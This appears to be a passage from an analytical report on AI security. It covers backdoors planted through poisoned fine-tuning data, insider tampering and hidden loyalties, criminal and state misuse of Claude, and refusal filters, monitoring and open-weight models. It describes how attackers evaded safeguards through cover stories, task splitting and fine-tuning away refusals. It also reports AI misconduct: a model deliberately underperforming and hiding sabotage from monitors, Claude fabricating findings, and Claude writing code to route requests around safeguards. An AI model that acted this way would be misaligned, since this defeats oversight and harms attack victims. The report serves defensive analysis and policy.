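Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and the name Michael, so training can link the hidden habit to either. The number task is the more prominent of the two, and linking the habit to it takes a smaller change to the model. But a normal conversation contains no number task, so the habit doesn't appear. The clean examples contain the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In their formula, the share of the habit that appears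 when a prompt mentions the trigger is

*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the habit to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%, close to the 72% they observed. However, they chose the constants for illustration, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

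In another experiment, more relevant to safety, they fine-tuned the same model on examples of cheating at small tasks, with an instruction that openly asked for cheating. Developers sometimes add such instructions hoping that the model will cheat only when told to. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time when the same instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before any training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the change.

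These rates come from the worst point in each training run. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning, on two small models, with poison the researchers made themselves. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German disappeared. With enough poisoned lists, the smaller model learned the habit without any clean data.

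Even so, the result is a problem for developers who buy data from several suppliers and test each batch separately, because a batch could pass that test and still create a backdoor once mixed with the rest. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing anything that identifies an example's source, such as a supplier's template, before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Testing a model trained on the full mixture would also help, if the testers happened to include the trigger.

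### Insiders and hidden loyalties

An employee who can edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, may be able to change its behaviour without poisoning its training data. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, bypassing the company's normal review. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible, so outsiders have only xAI's account of what happened.

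Rescorla mentions the affair as an example of what a malicious model provider could do. That doesn't match xAI's account of a rogue change well, but a user who receives propaganda can't tell whether the company or one employee put it there. The change was so clumsy that users noticed within hours, and a company can restore a system prompt in minutes.

A change to the weights would be much harder to find, because nobody can read billions of numbers and see what they will make a model do. Rescorla warns that a provider might be able to build a model that behaves normally in tests and maliciously in real use. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can also change it at any time or give particular customers a different version. A customer with a downloaded copy at least knows the model it tested is the one it is running.

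In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argued that a few people at a leading AI developer could make its models secretly loyal to them. The models would seem to serve their users and obey the law while advancing those few people's interests. If governments and armies came to rely on the same models, this loyalty could help those people take power. It might also pass from one model to the next, because companies increasingly use their current models to build new ones.

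Parts of this argument have some experimental support. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training and did not show up in ordinary tests. OpenAI found that Astra, when testers told it to, could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, and could sometimes hide sabotage from them. Astra had no hidden loyalty, but a disloyal model would need the same abilities.

Those results fall far short of a model that is secretly loyal to someone, though. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command with one kind of trigger. A hidden loyalty would have to work in situations its creators had not foreseen, and the model would have to judge when acting on it was worth the risk of discovery. Somebody among millions of users would probably notice a pattern if the model acted on it often, but a loyalty it hardly ever acted on would be of little use. The creators would also need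 to keep their colleagues from noticing odd training data, and later rounds of training might weaken what they had planted. No commercial model is publicly known to have had such a loyalty.

A crude backdoor from a single employee is therefore the more realistic danger. Companies can make a backdoor harder to plant by requiring a second person to approve any change to the training data, the weights or the system prompt, and by keeping a record that the person making the change can't edit. These controls are much weaker if the order comes from the head of the company, who can choose the second person and may control the record. In that case, an outsider with access to the training records might be the only person able to object.

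## How do criminals and spies misuse models they can reach, and what stops them?

Most people who misuse a model open an account, or buy one from a reseller, and ask for help, so they don't need to steal the model or tamper with it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which the company calls GTG-1002. This is still the best-documented case of spies using a commercial model to carry out attacks, although nearly everything known about it comes from Anthropic.

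### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

A human operator chose the target for each attack. The group's software then split the work into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, which is routine, legitimate work.

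Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead. Once inside, Claude collected credentials, worked out which systems each one opened and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. People also approved access to particularly sensitive systems and decided what data to take. Most of the tools were free programs that security testers already use.

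The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, so most attempts apparently failed. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

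Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its main evidence is that the campaign peaked at several requests a second, which nobody could do by hand. This is good evidence that software was driving the attack, but it doesn't show what percentage of the work it did. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Measured by time, Claude did about 96% of that job, but the operator's few minutes included the decision to attack, so the figure depends heavily on what one counts.

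Outside security researchers were sceptical when the report came out, largely because it gave them little to check. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the attackers' internet addresses or other traces that companies could have looked for in their own logs. It also didn't explain how it concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state. The basic story has since become easier to believe, because Anthropic has reported many similar attacks and published such traces for several of them. But Anthropic's own statements are still the only evidence for the attribution and the 80 to 90% figure.

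### The method spreads

Criminals were soon working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Most of the confirmed break-ins that Anthropic linked to this person used credentials from that search or from a second one that collected GitHub tokens.

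The affiliates often didn't understand the systems they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and left it to work out how. In one case they went from a stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The criminals stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and put it on a public website to press for a ransom.

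Anthropic also caught a Russian-speaking espionage group that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a security industry name for a group of Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents tested its malicious programs against security products and rewrote any that were detected until they no longer were. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise a new program, because the attackers had to build another by hand. This case is better supported than GTG-1002 because Microsoft had published its own account in July of one of the group's methods, infecting travellers' devices through hotel Wi-Fi.

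In all these cases a person still chose the victims. On November 16, 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attackers' system monitored widely used software for security updates. It compared the code before and after each update to infer the flaw, then wrote an attack and launched it against sites that might not have installed the update yet. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

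Google identified the attackers as Russian speakers from comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Somebody had to build the "fully automated" system and supply it with keys to AI models, but it is still a clear step beyond GTG-1002. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that Claude's false claims remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are probably less of an obstacle to a system that tries its attacks on real websites, because the results soon show which ones work.

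OpenAI's latest cases involve propaganda. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had closed. The Russians used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America and to forge leaked documents. But Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) notes that people wrote much of what the centre published. The Russians had recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different jobs.

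### What models made possible and what they made cheaper

Anthropic thinks the attacks are familiar and the only change is that one person can now do work that used to need a team. The criminals and spies in its September report got in through stolen credentials, phishing and equipment whose owners had not installed updates.

People have run online romance scams for decades, and some now use AI models to do it. Anthropic described a romance-scam bot in August 2025. In April 2026 it found a Chinese app studio running more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as real people. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these fake profiles exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. At 1,000 messages a day each, the studio would have needed nearly 170 human writers to do the same. It did hire some people, mainly for video calls, which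 Claude could not do.

For someone working alone, though, lower costs can make an attack possible. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The activist then put tens of millions of records from old and new breaches into a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement by name. A well-funded team could have built this years ago, but one person probably could not have.

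The strongest evidence that models give attackers something new involves zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Finding one and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, used to require rare expertise. In May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), Google confirmed for the first time that criminals had used AI to develop such an exploit. It bypassed the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes probably hindered them, and Google warned the tool's maker. The original account is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

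Anthropic's September report describes a more worrying case, in which a Chinese-speaking group had agents studying the software of network equipment around the clock. At least two of the group's members were undergraduates. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a single month. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, but the group confirmed in its own laboratory several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

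Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. Earlier in the year there were 11 a month, and in 2025 the average was eight a month. The August figure covers only one month, and the count doesn't show which flaws AI found. Defenders may also have become better at noticing attacks. AI also produces a lot of useless output. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work.

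It is easier to see that AI makes attackers faster. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that AI agents planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. The computer scientist Craig Costello points out in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that an update is public on release but protects only those who have installed it. An organisation that takes a fortnight to install updates is in much more danger if attackers need only hours to learn from them which flaws to exploit.

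More automation does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation mainly makes it worth attacking victims who were once too small to bother with. Most automated propaganda has so far had few readers. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded.

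### How much models help with biological weapons

Since there are few real attempts to study, researchers have measured this danger with controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in summer 2025 in which the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. About 5% of the group with AI and 7% of the group without it completed the main sequence of tasks, or four to five people in each group. The group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now badly out of date.

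Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help an expert do dangerous research, but it can no longer say so with certainty about its current models. In September 2026 it described five cases in which scientists, several with links to state programmes, used Claude for work that could lead to either medicines or weapons. The cases show that such researchers want American models enough to evade the company's restrictions. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and doesn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

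### Refusals and filters

Trained refusals work best when the harm is obvious. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. The propagandist then switched to stories with anonymous sources.

A model can refuse to assist misuse only if it detects it. GTG-1002 hid its purpose by using a cover story and splitting the work into small tasks. The dating apps' instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, for example when someone mentioned a serious illness, but Claude stayed in character.

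The filters that check requests and answers are usually smaller AI models. Developers train them on examples of harmful and harmless text to score how harmful new text is, and the system blocks anything that scores too high. Even if a user finds a prompt that gets the main model to produce harmful text, the filter may still catch it.

Anthropic's biology filter blocked one researcher's request for help with a grant application to make a virus more dangerous. It limited another researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Two projects on toxins went through largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built the filter to keep novices away from known weapons and these were experts working on new molecules. A fifth researcher was able to use Opus 5, a much stronger model, because the stated aim of the grant application was to make a virus less harmful. Opus 5 drafted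 the entire application in about an hour.

A stricter filter would have stopped some of this work, but also a great deal of medical research. Technical questions often don't reveal intent, so Anthropic concludes that a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". The developer can still limit the harm when a filter misjudges an honest user. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it sent some risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, so that these users would still get an answer, though a worse one.

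When one company turns people away, they may also go to another. The virus grant application came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer later made it send sensitive biology questions to models with looser safeguards. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

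### A hundred attackers among ten million customers

Account monitoring tracks what a customer does over days or weeks. It can catch attackers who split their work into innocent-looking pieces, and GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually exposed the group. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised AI to carry out an attack, so the company adjusted its monitoring to look for that.

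Wrong flags are an even bigger problem here than in the search for distillers, because attackers are much rarer. Suppose that only 100 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to attackers. Its monitor catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest customers, which sounds excellent. It will flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 honest customers. The general formula is

share of flags that are correct = (attackers × catch rate) ÷ (attackers × catch rate + honest accounts × false-flag rate)

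which here gives 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or about 1%. Catching the last attacker as well would hardly change this. Only a lower false-flag rate makes much difference:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 100 | 50% |

A company that automatically banned every flagged account would ban about 100 honest customers for each attacker. Having people investigate the accounts makes more sense, but at 20 minutes each, that would take about 3,400 hours, or two years of one person's work. A large developer can do this once, but not every day.

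A second automatic check could clear most of the wrongly flagged customers. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave only 98 attackers and about ten honest customers flagged. But the two checks are likely to make related mistakes. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a tester's requests can look just like a criminal's. If 1,000 of the wrongly flagged customers were testers, and neither check could tell them from attackers, more than nine in ten of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

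The burden of strict monitoring falls mostly on these testers. An attacker who loses an account can buy another, but a small security firm that loses its account may finish a client's work late. The delay leaves the client less safe if criminals are using a less restricted model to look for the same flaws.

### Asking who the customer is

Unlike filters, identity checks can separate testers from criminals. A tester can show a contract or an employer's confirmation, and a biologist can show that a university runs a suitable laboratory. Anthropic now argues that developers should offer the riskiest biological abilities only to users they have checked.

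Criminals already have ways to get past identity checks. A Russian-speaking group described in Anthropic's September report used bots to open accounts at financial exchanges and marketplaces and pass automated identity checks. The group also tricked real people into completing a genuine check, then took over the session. Strict checks also exclude honest people with no institution behind them, such as a hobbyist who finds flaws in free software.

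Confirming who someone is doesn't show what they intend either. The scientists in the biology cases were real scientists, so their credentials alone would not have revealed a problem. But knowing where they worked helped Anthropic judge the risk. The grant application on the more dangerous virus looked worse once the company saw that a military institute would do the research.

This requires the company to know a lot about its customers. Anthropic learned from the Chinese group's use of Claude that one member was interviewing for a job at a security company. It also searched 30 days of activity by institutions linked to hostile states and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the company had to look into the work of many people who were doing nothing dangerous.

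Some customers avoid part of this scrutiny through zero data retention. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want it, and the thefts from hosts in 2026 showed that stored data can leak. But the platform that served the virologists also used zero data retention, so investigators could not see their requests later. Anthropic wants to keep at least some data from users of its riskiest biological abilities. Storing only the requests that a filter flags would be less intrusive, but it would have preserved little of GTG-1002's campaign because most of the requests looked harmless.

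### Releasing a model to a chosen few

A developer can also keep its most dangerous model from the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

How much restricting access helps depends on how far ahead the model is. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a less clear lead in finding them. The selected organisations therefore had only months to make repairs. Members of a private forum also got around the restriction and were using the model on the day it was announced.

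Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos or Fable models up to August 2026, and all the hacking in its September report involved weaker models. This suggests that the extra safeguards help, but there are other possible explanations. Fable 5 had been public for less than three months, and attackers were doing well enough with models that were easier to misuse. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

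Criminals want the restricted models. The Russian-speaking group that beat the identity checks attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude through one of them. Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

Restricted release is hardest on defenders whom nobody thinks to invite. Large banks and software companies are obvious choices, but much of the internet depends on free software that a few volunteers maintain. These volunteers need the model at least as much, and are less likely to have a contact at Anthropic.

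### Sharing what the companies know

A ban stops an attacker at one company, and often only briefly. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new names. Telling others about an attacker can make it harder for the attacker to start again elsewhere.

Sharing information also lets companies see more of an operation. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so each provider saw only part of the scheme. Anthropic passed details to those providers, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores sold the apps. In another case, Anthropic found the propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

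Victims need a quick warning more than a detailed one. Anthropic warned organisations during the ten days it spent mapping GTG-1002's campaign. A public report two months later could help others recognise the method, but it came too late to protect the victims' data.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI. They choose what to publish, and a striking case may help them look vigilant or sell security products. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones and not typical. It sees only what people do with Claude, and usually loses track of stolen data or propaganda once it leaves the company's systems. Google has somewhat broader evidence because victims call in its investigators whichever model the attackers used.

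None of these reports estimates how many attackers the company missed. The number of banned accounts can rise because misuse is growing or because the monitoring has improved, and outsiders can't tell which. The 99% catch rate in the example above is an assumption. To measure the real rate, someone would need access to the companies' logs and permission to run test attacks against their monitors.

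## What changes when anyone can download the model?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't read logs, close accounts or recall the copies that people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 assessment by Britain's AI Security Institute, adds that the developer can no longer improve the safeguards as people discover weaknesses in them. The developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user, but the developer of an open model can only publish a safer version, and criminals can keep using the old one.

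### How long refusals last

Removing a downloaded model's refusals takes little further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to make such safeguards resist tampering. Researchers had consistently undone these safeguards within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights. The paper quotes a 2023 explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. A little more training then brings them back.

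Attackers often don't need to remove a model's safeguards. AISI tested two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks in 2026 and found that their safeguards did little to prevent misuse. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but complied when the testers tried again. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with possible military uses. These results partly reflect the developers' choices, since they could have trained their models to refuse more, but a determined attacker would probably have removed those refusals.

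A model's size is harder to get around. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most people who want to use the model therefore have to rent it from a host, which can keep logs and close accounts.

Renting is cheap, though. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip also match the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

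### Three months behind, or seven?

When a developer keeps a dangerous model from the public, defenders can prepare until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Estimates of that lag range from about two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a broad index of tests. On December 3, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out.

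Epoch AI's October estimate covers hacking only. Lee and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on their index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare this with 157 for GPT-5.4, released in March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, released in April. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

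The difference probably exists mainly because open models are weaker at hacking than at most other tasks. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index for the first part of 2026, two or three months less than its figure for hacking. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may explain this pattern, because the trained model learns best the topics its developer asked the other model about.

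The two estimates also cover different models, because Epoch published its figure 19 days before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights came out. Epoch includes restricted models such as Mythos Preview, whereas Raschka counts only those the public can use. That difference had little effect here, because GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and also outscored GLM-5.3.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed the frontier by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

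AISI's test results fall between Raschka's and Epoch's. In July, AISI put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic announced Mythos 5 on June 9, almost five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

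| Estimate | Ability tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months at release |

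For a model like Mythos Preview, the hacking estimates are more relevant than the general ones. Selected defenders got access to it on April 7, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 211 days later. If Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks at least as well as Mythos Preview, as its results against the newer Mythos 5 suggest, the restriction delayed public access to that level of hacking ability by at most seven months. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks that GLM-5.3 had already reached that level, which would make the delay shorter, but GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, at 160 against 165.

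Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that governments could no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. This is probably right in the long run, but defenders can repair a lot of software in seven months, so the delay was worthwhile if they used it.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data, so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do.

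Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth.

One reason may be that Moonshot started too late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, a large part of it practice on tasks in hundreds of fields. Filtering the new material would not remove anything K3 had already learned. Hacking also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot could hardly cut from a model it sells to programmers. A model that gets better at finding and repairing bugs is likely to get better at exploiting them.

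It is unclear whether Moonshot achieved its aim. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7%, higher than the released Kimi K3.1 Pro. By that measure, Kimi gave attackers little they didn't already have. But AISI calls Kimi the first open-weight model to perform at the level of Mythos 5 on the institute's simulated networks.

Filtering has worked better in biology. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A simple program picked out documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In some versions, a small language model then checked some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase.

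The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that relied on safeguards added after training.

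These results are encouraging, but Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. A much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the science that remains. The 300 million tokens were also less than a thousandth of the original training data, so a well-funded attacker could train for longer. The questions tested knowledge that might help with a weapon, which is only part of what someone would need to make one.

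The biggest weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody gives it the documents or it finds them with a search tool. Another technique, which scrambles how the model processes harmful topics internally, gave some protection against this. But none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents.

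Filtering is therefore most useful against novices who don't know which documents they need, and less useful against experts, who already have the literature. It also takes knowledge away from honest biologists. The developer of a closed model can give vetted laboratories an unfiltered version, but if the developer of an open model publishes one for them, anyone can download it.

### The case for publishing weights

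People who run a model on their own machines don't have to send their data to anyone. This became a much stronger argument for downloadable models after the thefts from Fireworks AI and other hosts in autumn 2026, in which customers lost data through no fault of their own. AISI adds that nobody can change or withdraw a downloaded model that a hospital or factory has come to depend on. But the best open models are so large that many organisations will use a host anyway and lose some of these benefits.

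Open weights also let outsiders check a model without the developer's permission. Brown and colleagues needed the weights of Qwen2 to find out how far a thief could compress them, and AISI uses open models in some of its own safety research. A developer could give its weights to selected researchers instead, but then it would be choosing its own critics. A harder objection to answer is that scrutiny leads to repairs only in future versions, so attackers can keep using the old copies after researchers find a serious flaw.

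Publishing weights can also help a company compete. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) describes how Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power. Other companies could serve those customers once they had the weights. Several hosts can then compete to offer the same model, which should keep prices down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called a world dominated by open models "full AI communism" and "a dystopian hellscape". OpenAI would lose a lot of business in such a world, but a company can't easily pay for frontier research if its rivals are allowed to sell the result.

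Defenders need capable models too. Someone using a model to investigate a break-in has to show it malicious code and stolen credentials. A closed model's filters may block such requests, and the victim may not want to send that material to another company.

But the attacker can download the same model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test on Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Firefox's developers publish fixes to its code before the update reaches users. In the test, GLM-5.3 turned fixes published during this gap into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure victims to a malicious web page, as Lambert points out, which is a real obstacle but one that criminals overcome every day.

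Lambert, a prominent defender of open models, had argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the Mythos weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month by then, with little public sign of disaster. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October, including the ones in PHP. At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

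The lack of a visible disaster is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weak evidence about ordinary crime, because victims often don't discover or report a break-in for months. Investigators also can't easily tell whether an attacker used an open model. Anthropic found GTG-1002 in its own records, but if the group had run GLM-5.3 on a private server, Anthropic would have had no such records. The cases that AI companies publish are therefore weak evidence of how much crime involves open models.

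### Where a supervisor still has influence

A supervisor has the most influence before a developer publishes the weights. It should ask how much the model would add to what people can already download, as well as whether the model is dangerous. When Amazon released Ergo, it was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so blocking it would have denied attackers very little unless it had some unusual skill. Blocking the first open model to reach a new level of capability would matter much more. But the leading open models are Chinese, and an American or European supervisor cannot order Moonshot, Kimi's developer, to keep its weights private. That decision is up to the company and Beijing, whatever happens to China's draft export controls.

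Tests have to come early enough to affect the decision to publish a model's weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on October 23 and published the weights 12 days later. AISI published its hacking results on December 8, more than a month after the weights came out. Defenders can still learn from such results what capabilities attackers now have. Earlier in the year, for example, NIST reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

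Tests before release should also cover the model as attackers will use it, with its refusals removed and with extra training and good tools. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance out of open models, so its figures probably underestimate them slightly.

After release, a supervisor could still expect large hosts to check customers and watch for attacks, as the developer of a closed model does. Moonshot already has a way to find some of these hosts, because Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement. According to TechInformed, the requirement doesn't apply to internal use. A company can therefore run the model privately without asking Moonshot, and a criminal gang would ignore the licence. Rules for hosts will also matter less as smaller models improve, because more people will be able to run them without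 a host.

The remaining option is to make attacks less likely to succeed whichever model the attacker uses. For software, that mostly means fixing flaws faster. In the Firefox test, the attacks relied on the days between when a fix was published and when the update arrived. Browser makers can shorten that period by keeping fixes private until the update is ready, although this is awkward for a project whose volunteers work in public. Users can then reduce the risk by installing the update promptly.

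## What could a public supervisor see and order?

A supervisor has little control over a model that anyone can download, but most of the strongest models stay on their developers' servers. A public authority with the right to inspect those companies might find problems that the companies have missed or not disclosed, and require them to address those problems.

### A ban with a way out

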